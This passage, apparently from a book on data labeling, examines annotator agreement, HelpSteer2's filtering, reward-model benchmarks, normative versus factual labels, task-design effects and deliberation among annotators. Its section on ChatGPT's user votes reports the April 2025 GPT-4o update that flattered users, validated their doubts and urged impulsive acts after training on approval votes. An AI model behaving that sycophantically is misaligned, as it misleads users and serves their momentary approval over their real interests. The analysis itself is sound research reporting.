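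weighted kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the average squared difference expected by chance. A four-point disagreement therefore counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the first round of collection and rose to 0.706 after several changes. The researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions, and kept only the three closest ratings. Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation, and removed the work of annotators it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. The paper doesn't separate the effect of clearer guidelines, which can bring people to real agreement, from the effects of the other changes, which mostly remove disagreement. The researchers then raised kappa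 to 0.791 by deleting the roughly 10% of items whose remaining ratings still differed by more than two points.

NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. Answers received 3.41 ratings on average, so about a fifth must have needed the two extra annotators. Keeping three ratings per answer and deleting a tenth of the items would remove only about 20% of the ratings. Most of the discarded annotations must therefore have been removed during the quality checks, which the paper describes only briefly.

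The final dataset is small only by item count, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each. Three ratings for each of the 21,362 answers come to about 64,000, and if half of the ratings collected were discarded, annotators must have produced roughly 130,000. That is close to the number of judgments in some of the large datasets NVIDIA compared it with.

### The comparison on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained four reward models from the same base model, Llama 3 70B, each on a different dataset. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, has more than 160,000 comparisons. Open Assistant, from a public crowdsourcing project, has more than 10,000 conversation trees, in which several answers can follow the same message. The original HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers, each rated by one annotator.

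The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, where a reward model must give the better of two answers a higher score. Random guessing would get about 50% right. The overall score is the average of the four categories that follow it in the table and leaves out Prior Sets, an optional fifth category.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
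| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 led by almost 10 points overall. It led by more than 20 points on Chat Hard, where both answers look good, but had no advantage on the ordinary Chat items, where one answer is usually much better than the other.

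The closest comparison is between the two HelpSteer datasets, because the same company used similar guidelines and the same five ratings for both. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per answer, and the model trained on it scored 22.7 points higher. But the datasets also differed in their answers and prompts. HelpSteer's answers all came from one model and averaged about 500 characters, while HelpSteer2's came from newer and more varied models and averaged about 1,500. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks such as summarizing a document, and HelpSteer2's were mostly everyday conversations. The model trained on HelpSteer did little better than guessing on safety and reasoning, perhaps because its training data contained little relevant to either.

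Wang and colleagues also credit their training method, since a rating gives the model more information than a choice between two answers. A later NVIDIA experiment makes this explanation less likely. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released annotators' direct comparisons of the same pairs of answers and trained models on either ratings or comparisons. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, models trained on ratings scored 92.4 and 93.0 on RewardBench, and models trained only on comparisons scored between 91.5 and 92.7. The choice of format evidently affects scores much less than the choice of dataset.

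Wang and colleagues tuned the weights that combined the five predicted ratings into one score, apparently using RewardBench's own prompts, which could have inflated the 88.8. The later model that scored 93.0 eases this concern because it predicted only helpfulness and so had no weights to tune.

The better answers, the choice of prompts and the agreement between annotators all remain possible causes. Wang and colleagues write that early explorations showed agreement to be crucial, but they don't report those explorations. To measure the effect of agreement, they would have had to train one model on the filtered ratings and another on all the ratings of the same answers.

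Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, came close to doing this. They obtained the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, including those for pairs that NVIDIA had deleted, and trained small reward models based on Llama 3 8B. A model trained on majority preferences matched annotators' choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.8% for one trained on every annotator's preference. With ratings instead of preferences, the figures were 66.9% and 67.5%. Combining the labels therefore made no clear difference to accuracy. They tested majority vote rather than the deletion of contested pairs, and their test set included contested pairs, on which no model can match every annotator. Even so, the results give little reason to think that agreement alone produced HelpSteer2's lead.

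### How RewardBench treats contested answers

Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench to avoid contested answers. They chose pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can verify, such as a bug or a false statement in the other answer. Of RewardBench's 2,985 items, 1,431 test mathematics or programming. Some chat items pair an answer rated 10 out of 10 with one rated 1.

The 740 safety items do involve value judgments, because somebody had to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. The correct choice is the refusal for a dangerous or offensive request and the helpful answer for a harmless request that contains alarming words. A reward model's score does not improve if it reflects people's disagreement about a request.

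The Prior Sets category, by contrast, contains test data from older datasets in which annotators or forum users only indicated which text they preferred. Lambert and colleagues give it half the weight of the other categories because the data is noisy and the tasks are poorly defined. They also note that accuracy on some of these datasets seems to be limited to 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues left the category out of their total, arguing that it favors models trained on the same datasets.

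On Prior Sets, the four Llama models scored within 2.3 points of each other, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored lowest. HH-RLHF probably had the advantage that Wang and colleagues describe, since Prior Sets includes some of its test data. But Open Assistant and the original HelpSteer did no worse than HelpSteer2 without that advantage. So training on HelpSteer2 made the reward model much better at choosing between answers when one is verifiably better, but not measurably better at predicting ordinary preferences.

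*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It still measures accuracy, so each comparison needs an answer that counts as correct.

### Agreement produced by deletion

*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows most clearly how filtering can raise kappa without annotators changing their preferences. Annotators said which of two answers was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa of these raw preferences was 0.489. The researchers kept the three closest preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878.

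The last step removed pairs on which, for example, two people slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, so neither opinion entered the training data. A majority vote would have kept such a pair and labeled the first answer as better.

Keeping only the closest ratings can also hide a large minority. Suppose five annotators rate an answer's helpfulness as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The closest three are 3, 4 and 4, so the dataset shows near agreement that the answer is very helpful. But the average of all five ratings is 2.4, and two of the five annotators found the answer almost useless.

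This rule can even produce agreement from random ratings. Among any five ratings from 0 to 4, either the lowest three or the highest three must lie within two points of each other, because the scale is four points long. If five people chose their ratings at random, the closest three would lie within one point of each other 89% of the time, and weighted kappa calculated from those three would be about 0.8.

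The kappa of 0.791 was calculated after this kind of selection, so it is a poor measure of how far NVIDIA's original annotators agreed. They were not rating at random, since only about a fifth of the answers needed extra annotators, and random ratings would have triggered them about half the time. The final filter still removed some items, presumably because some had fewer than five usable ratings or because the same three people had to be close on both answers.

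Some of the deleted ratings were surely careless, and removing those does no harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others came from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. The limit applies in the same way to careless annotators and to careful ones with unusual standards.

### Why HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed

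Zhang and colleagues found that in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 before filtering, annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In 15% of all pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, rating their preferred answer at least two points above the other. When the researchers kept every annotator, agreement about which answer was better, and by how much, was low (a weighted kappa of 0.389).

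They then sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement and did the same for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |
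| Unclear request | 22% | 20% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 22% | 14% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 0% | 16% |

Most of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 was therefore about what kind of answer people like. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the database software in the first person and the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Errors were a factor in about a quarter of the pairs. In those pairs, some annotators may have missed a false statement or thought it less serious than others did. Filtering probably improved the labels in some of these cases.

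The researchers inferred the causes of the annotators' disagreements from the text and didn't ask the annotators, as did the linguist who sorted split votes on tweets for Sandri and colleagues. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

A preference for short answers is hardly a moral conviction, so a company might reasonably follow the majority. The same filter would do more damage in a dataset with sensitive prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from a collection designed to test whether chatbots are harmless, and MultiPref's annotators disagreed over how to answer someone who asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected physical discipline altogether, and the other described acceptable forms. Keeping only the three closest opinions on such a pair could remove one side of a real dispute over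 values. Other researchers have collected preference data to preserve differences between groups.

### How reward models score contested pairs

A good reward model should give similar scores to two answers when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models don't do this. They trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for each pair of answers. The gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.34 where they had strong opposing preferences, and 0.86 where most of them considered the pair a tie. A chatbot trained with this model would get nearly as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

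The researchers tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could identify the contested pairs. All the standard reward models they trained on HelpSteer2 had a ROC AUC between 0.48 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, whether they learned from combined labels or from every annotator's label. One reason may be that a standard reward model gives each answer a single number, so equal scores could mean that everybody finds the two answers equally good or that half the people strongly prefer each one.

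Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a spread of ratings for each answer. One version estimated the probability of each of the five ratings, and treated an answer as divisive if it was likely to get both the lowest and the highest. It had an AUC of 0.648 for finding contested pairs and matched annotators' preferences 65.9% of the time, slightly less often than the standard models. Another version, which predicted an average and a variance, had an AUC of 0.582 and an accuracy of 68.4%, as good as any standard model. The models therefore lost little or no accuracy by keeping information about disagreement, but neither version detected disagreement very reliably.

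The problem also affects tests in which a language model judges the answers. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark made from real conversations. On 21 of these, some chatbots had complied with a request and others had refused it. In all 21 cases, WildBench's judge preferred the answers that complied. A chatbot would therefore lose points for following a company policy of refusing whenever a substantial minority objects.

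### Larger datasets

NVIDIA kept its filtering rules when it expanded the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They added science, programming and 13 languages other than English, and hired people with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. They write that wide disagreement between annotators suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. Agreement in the final data, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.890.

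Annotators from Scale AI mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while those from a second company, Translated, more often reported slight preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier. If training was the cause, some of the strength of the reported preferences reflects how annotators were trained rather than how strongly they preferred an answer.

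By then NVIDIA's researchers considered RewardBench obsolete, because the best models scored above 95% and could exploit quirks such as a difference in format between right and wrong math answers. Their best standard reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two newer benchmarks, about 10 points above the previous best results they knew of.

A model trained on a much larger dataset soon did better than NVIDIA's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and selected 26 million for training. Their 8-billion-parameter model, much smaller than NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter one, scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. It also scored 77.3% on a test of real users' preferences, where none of the earlier open reward models in the comparison exceeded 64.2%. Large datasets can therefore beat small, carefully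 filtered ones, even at predicting what people like.

Careful selection was still essential. Annotators first checked a relatively small number of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. They focused on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong, much as Google's method had focused on borderline ads. In the final stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions of pairs without further human help. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the starting model. A selected sample of about 290,000 pairs was enough to beat the previous best open model.

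Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested what made human checking useful. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks and had the same annotators check comparable sets of pairs in three ways. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from differences between the sets. When they also saw a description of the task and guidelines for that pair, it rose by 1.1. When they followed the full protocol and could use search engines and other tools, it rose by 3.2. Sap and colleagues had similarly found that a little information about dialect changed how people labeled tweets. Both results suggest that developers can gain a good deal by giving annotators better information before hiring more of them.

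A language model drafted the guidelines for each pair, and people corrected some of them. The model therefore influenced the standard that annotators applied. This is fairly harmless when annotators judge whether a program runs, but it matters more when they judge which answer treats a user well.

The researchers had also rejected some pairs because people or language models preferred the answer labeled worse. They reversed the labels on these pairs and added them to the training data, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels must have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards. But reversing a label treats the first judgment as a mistake, and on a matter of taste it may only replace one person's preference with another's.

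### ChatGPT's user votes

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favored pleasing users over giving them good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

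ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these votes to its existing signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

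Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. Results also looked good in an A/B test, which compared the votes, preferences and usage of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time.

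OpenAI then had to choose between favorable numbers and a few testers' vague doubts. It released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Random error or a shared bias

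The model moved consistently towards agreeing with people, which suggests a preference that many users shared. Random voting errors are a poor explanation because they would have pushed it in no particular direction.

More votes make such a preference easier for a model to learn. Suppose users approve of 52% of flattering answers and 50% of equally useful plain ones. With 100 votes on each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, too large to detect the two-point gap. With a million votes on each, the margin is about 0.14 points, and a model can reliably earn more reward by flattering users.

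Whether this was error depends on what the votes were meant to measure. They may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment. But OpenAI also wanted answers that served users' longer-term interests and followed its Model Spec, a published set of rules that discourages sycophancy, and by that standard the votes contained systematic error. Some users may have disliked the flattery from the start, but OpenAI didn't say in its account how opinion was divided, and people who vote may differ from those who don't.

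The A/B test couldn't expose the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of votes, and a model that had learned to win users' approval would do well on those votes.

NVIDIA's filtering wouldn't have helped either. ChatGPT users vote on their own private conversations, so an answer seldom gets votes from several people. Even if it did, keeping only the votes that agreed most closely would preserve a taste for flattery that most people share, and might discard the votes of people who disliked it. Wang and colleagues dealt with the known bias toward long answers by having annotators rate verbosity separately. The same approach could work for flattery, but only if developers anticipate the problem.

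The incident gives only limited support to the case for experts. The testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify what it was, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

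OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It didn't promise to stop training on users' votes. It still called user feedback critical to its decisions, but said it was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

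## Dress codes, school meals and online comments: how the question changes the label

OpenAI wanted to know which answers served ChatGPT's users well, but users voted for the answers they liked. Labels can go wrong even when the question annotators answer is much closer to the one the developer wants answered. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared asking whether an item has the features a rule forbids with asking whether it breaks the rule. Logically, the two questions should have the same answer.

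Developers may use answers to the first question as answers to the second. A company that bans obscene comments might buy labels for obscenity, train a classifier on them and remove whatever it flags. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that this is standard practice, although companies rarely publish how they collect labels. Their examples include Google's Perspective API and a system that checks clothing on construction sites.

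### One meal, two questions

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four short rules based on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet rules and forum guidelines. Each rule listed three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them.

| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Clothing | Shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt |
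| Meals | High in sugar; contains a lot of fried food; has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets | Dog is large; is not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Comments | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene |

Each rule had a set of 2,000 photos or comments, chosen because they could arguably have at least one of the features. Crowd annotators in the United States and Canada labeled them, with 20 people per item in each condition. Nobody worked in more than one condition for the same rule.

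In the factual condition, annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about the features and never saw the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, recording a violation for each annotator who had said yes to any feature. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

In an invented example, people judge a photo of a burger with a small salad. In the factual condition, 2 of 20 people say the meal is high in sugar, 6 say it contains a lot of fried food, and 8 say it has too little fruit and vegetables. These 16 answers come from 11 people, because some said yes more than once. The if-then step therefore gives a violation score of 11/20, or 55%, although no single feature got a majority. In the normative condition, another 20 people read the school's policy, and 7 (35%) say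 the meal breaks it. By majority vote, the school would ban the meal under the factual labels but serve it under the normative ones.

### The size of the gap

Annotators found more violations in the factual condition in all four settings. The average share was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average gap per item regardless of its direction, which ranged from about 10 points for clothing and comments to 20 for meals and pets. This measure exaggerates the effect because small groups differ by chance. Two groups of 20 people answering the same question would differ by about 10 points on average if each person had a 20% chance of seeing a violation.

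The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. Chance alone could produce that 3.5% at the 5% threshold the researchers used, so the evidence for comments comes from the average across all 2,000. The test also misses many real differences, because two groups of 20 must differ by roughly 30 points to reach significance when opinion is fairly evenly divided. The conditions differed significantly on 63.3% of contested meals, those where at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest.

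### Why people were more lenient about rules

Annotators who read a dress code learn that the clothes are for an office or school, and that alone may change how they judge a skirt's length. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third group the factual questions and told them the setting but not the rule. On average, this group's labels still differed significantly from the normative ones in all four settings. Knowing the setting did not significantly change the factual labels for meals and pets. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

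The if-then step may explain part of the gap, because it gives annotators three chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly say yes to 5% of questions, an item with none of the features has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of counting as a violation. With a single question about the rule, the chance is 5%. But annotators in the factual condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often, which the if-then step can't explain.

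Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a yes could harm somebody. Suppose an annotator believes with probability p that an item breaks the rule. If a false accusation has cost a and a missed violation has cost m, the annotator should call it a violation only when

p > a / (a + m)

If a false accusation and a missed violation seem equally bad, the threshold for saying that a skirt breaks the dress code is 50% certainty. If a false accusation seems three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. An annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then call it short but say that it doesn't break the dress code. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it.

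Leniency isn't necessarily a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human rulings should learn from human rulings, and point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. But a landlord who wants the rule against large dogs applied literally might reasonably prefer the factual labels.

### The cost to a trained model

The researchers trained classifiers on either the factual or the normative labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items in all four settings. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or from removing 50% to 95% of the data.

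These two comparisons agree fairly well with the effective-sample rule, n(1 − 2e)². Under this rule, 100 labels with 20% random error are as useful as 36 correct labels, and 100 with 40% random error are as useful as 4, so the errors have the same effect as removing 64% to 96% of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues had about 1,400 items per rule for training and validation. If they removed whole items, between 70 and 700 items labeled with the right question were as useful as all 1,400 labeled with the wrong one.

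Using a larger model improved accuracy less than changing the question put to labelers. On comments, replacing the small language model ALBERT with the larger BERT raised accuracy by 2.1% when both were trained on factual labels. Keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels raised it by 5.5%, although this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

The normative test labels put the factual classifiers at a disadvantage by design, and a test with factual labels would probably have favored them. So the experiment measures how much worse a classifier does when it is trained on one question and judged on another. It doesn't show that normative labels are better for every purpose.

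### Why more labels or more agreement don't help

Answers to the wrong question behave like systematic label error, so collecting more of them makes the wrong result more certain. Suppose 55% of potential annotators would give factual answers that make the burger a violation, but only 35% would say it breaks the policy. A majority vote on the factual answers of 1,001 people would almost always ban the burger.

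Twenty labels per item, far more than most datasets have, didn't remove the gap, and a small set of consensus labels wouldn't either. Three experts can agree that a dog is large without judging whether it should be allowed in the building. Filtering for agreement might make the mismatch look smaller, because in most settings the two conditions differed more on contested items. But the classifier would still have to classify contested items in use, and it would have learned little about them in training.

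Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that developers who want to use an existing dataset should at least build a test set by asking labelers the same question the model will be used to answer. They also suggest further training on normative labels, though they didn't test this.

### Applying a policy or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues draw a different distinction, between prescriptive labeling, which follows a stated policy, and descriptive labeling, which records annotators' personal opinions. Balagopalan and colleagues instead use "descriptive" for their factual condition, in which annotators report an item's features rather than their opinions of it.

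In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with a one-sentence definition.

Only the group with the guidelines agreed closely. The group with the definition agreed no better than the descriptive group and tended to disagree about the same posts, so asking about criteria instead of feelings did not by itself improve agreement. The three annotators in Davidson and colleagues' dataset had split two to one on all 200 posts, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably have been higher in every group.

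Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and abuse and judged that the Davidson dataset and the earlier one by Waseem and Hovy fit neither. Waseem and Hovy gave annotators 11 criteria, but one criterion, whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag", left them to decide what is problematic.

Balagopalan and colleagues group both of these approaches with their own factual condition, because annotators judge whether a post is hateful and not whether it violates a platform's policy. The difference is small, since asking whether a post meets criteria is close to asking whether it breaks a rule. Still, the prescriptive annotators weren't told that a yes would count against anyone. If being told this is what makes people lenient, a platform could get excellent agreement with detailed guidelines and still remove more posts than it would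 if the same annotators judged violations.

### The layout of the task

Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 crowd annotators label 3,000 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets in one of five layouts. Some annotators saw the options "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen, and others answered separate questions in different orders. Depending on the layout, they marked 26.8% to 33.5% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% to 59.0% as offensive. Both figures were lowest with the single screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks.

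The effect on trained models was modest. A BERT classifier trained on offensive-language labels from the single screen scored 77.2% on a test that combined all five layouts, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other four. (The score averages accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets.)

Language models that label data are even more sensitive to task design. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same tweets in 12 task designs. When a model repeated a task, its labels closely matched its earlier ones (median kappa 0.91). When the design changed, for instance from showing one tweet at a time to showing six, agreement fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs.

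For offensive language, the margin of error from sampling 3,000 tweets was ±1.5 percentage points. It rose to ±12.8 points when Reiter and colleagues also accounted for the choice of design and model. Labeling more tweets with one model and one design would shrink only the sampling error.

Testing a design on people doesn't show how a language model will respond to it. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points, but raised the share for the language models by 2.7 points.

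### Real moderation policies

Real policies are much longer and vaguer than a rule with three features. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's. A long policy might spell out exceptions that a feature question omits, which would narrow the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found, or it might leave more room for judgment, which would widen the gap. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run the factual and normative conditions with a full policy, but several recent studies test parts of the problem.

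People can agree well when they apply a real policy. Two researchers on Majumdar and colleagues' project labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts and reached a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled disagreements. But the sample had many easy cases, because a quarter of the posts came from verified organizations and contained no violations, and another quarter were random posts with very few.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, applied Twitter's 2022 hate policy to 540,000 tweets, each labeled by three trained native speakers. They write that even human annotators "only moderately agree" at the boundary between hate and other speech. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), legal experts also disagreed when they applied Greek, Italian and British law to the same tweets. They differed over what could incite violence and how far to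 consider current events.

When Majumdar and colleagues had language models moderate posts using only short descriptions of each violation, the models flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates. The models' strictness with short descriptions resembles the harshness of the factual condition, but here the researchers changed how much information the models had, not the question.

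Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested the if-then step on AI models, using definitions of hate speech from four research datasets. Given the same definition, the models either gave a verdict directly or answered separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, which a fixed rule then combined. Splitting the question significantly improved agreement with the datasets' labels in 20% of comparisons and reduced it in about 37%. Most of the rules required a yes to every question, so a single mistaken no could cause a hateful text to be labeled as not hateful, whereas in Balagopalan and colleagues' rules a single mistaken yes could cause an acceptable item to be labeled as a violation. The direction of the error therefore depends partly on how the rule combines the answers.

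The closest study that used people and a real policy is *Who Should Set the Standards?* by Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025). They collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, mostly about the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against 24 short definitions taken from Facebook's standards, then said whether they personally thought it should be removed. The annotators found a violation in 40.6% of judgments but favored removal in only 28.8%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.522 for violations and 0.366 for personal opinions, so the policy improved agreement, but much less than the guidelines did in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

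For 28% of the posts, none of the ten annotators saw a violation. The sample is skewed because people who felt wronged chose which posts to submit. The annotators also saw only a summary of the standards. But some of their disagreement with Facebook seems to come from different readings of the same words. One post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook bans praise for people involved in terrorism, and Magdy and colleagues think it may have read the prayer as support, while the annotators saw it as common decency. A classifier trained on the annotators' consensus labels would learn their reading of the policy, even if Facebook intended another.

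## When annotators discuss their labels: crowd workers, eye specialists and a public constitution

In nearly all the datasets described so far, annotators worked alone, so someone who noticed what the others had missed could only cast one vote. When annotators deliberate, that person can tell the others, but the others can also talk that person out of it.

### Exchanging arguments

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested written arguments on a task with right answers. Annotators decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules aren't obvious. For example, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but someone who works in a city doesn't count as having lived there. Annotators answered, wrote a justification, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their answer. They never talked to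 each other directly.

On ten hard sentences, 51 annotators who only answered were right 59% of the time, and 116 who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time. The second group was already at 66% before reading anyone else's argument, so more than half of the gain seems to come from having to write a justification.

In an early version of the system, bad arguments led almost as many annotators away from the right answer as good ones led towards it. Annotators changed 46% of their answers when the researchers wrote the arguments and 20% when other annotators wrote them, but the changes prompted by the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be correct. Drapeau and colleagues got better results by selecting annotators whose own justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. These annotators were right 78% of the time after reconsidering.

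Each step cost $0.05. With a budget of $1.20 per sentence, the full system with selected annotators got 84% of 20 hard sentences right. Spending the same amount on independent answers got 58% right by majority vote, and 64% with a statistical method that gives reliable annotators more weight. If 23 annotators were each right 58% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 78% of the time. The majority did no better than one person, so the annotators must have shared many of their mistakes, and votes beyond the first three or four hardly helped.

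However, the test has a serious weakness because the correct answer to all 20 sentences was yes. It can't distinguish a system that helps people find the right answer from one that makes them more inclined to say yes.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) had annotators with opposing answers discuss them in a live chat. They first trained the annotators and tested them on the rules. On 23 sentences, most of them from the earlier experiment, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points for 38 annotators, and by 6.8 points for 12 others who only read a written counterargument. Another 12 people solved seven word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers each, and their accuracy rose from 56 correct answers out of 84 (66.7%) to 83 (98.8%).

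Live discussion is slow and expensive. Discussing a sentence took almost four minutes on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument, and each participant earned $0.50 per discussion. The annotators held 147 discussions about the 23 sentences, at a cost of about $6.40 per sentence. The same money would buy 128 independent answers at Drapeau and colleagues' rates. Chen and colleagues accept that developers who only need training data may do better to buy more noisy labels. They recommend discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

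### Disagreements that discussion leaves open

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) added a task with no official answer: judging whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Each of the 316 annotators judged either these reviews or the same kind of sentences about people and places. The researchers chose reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. They put annotators in groups of three, with one dissenter each, to discuss each case in two rounds of chat. Each member then chose a final label privately, with "irresolvable" as a third option.

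Annotators earned $6 for completing all four sessions, so three people who each revisited the maximum of ten cases would cost at least $1.80 per case, before bonuses. On 25 sentences with known answers, annotators were significantly more accurate after discussion, although the size of the gain appears only in a chart. The researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the score, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

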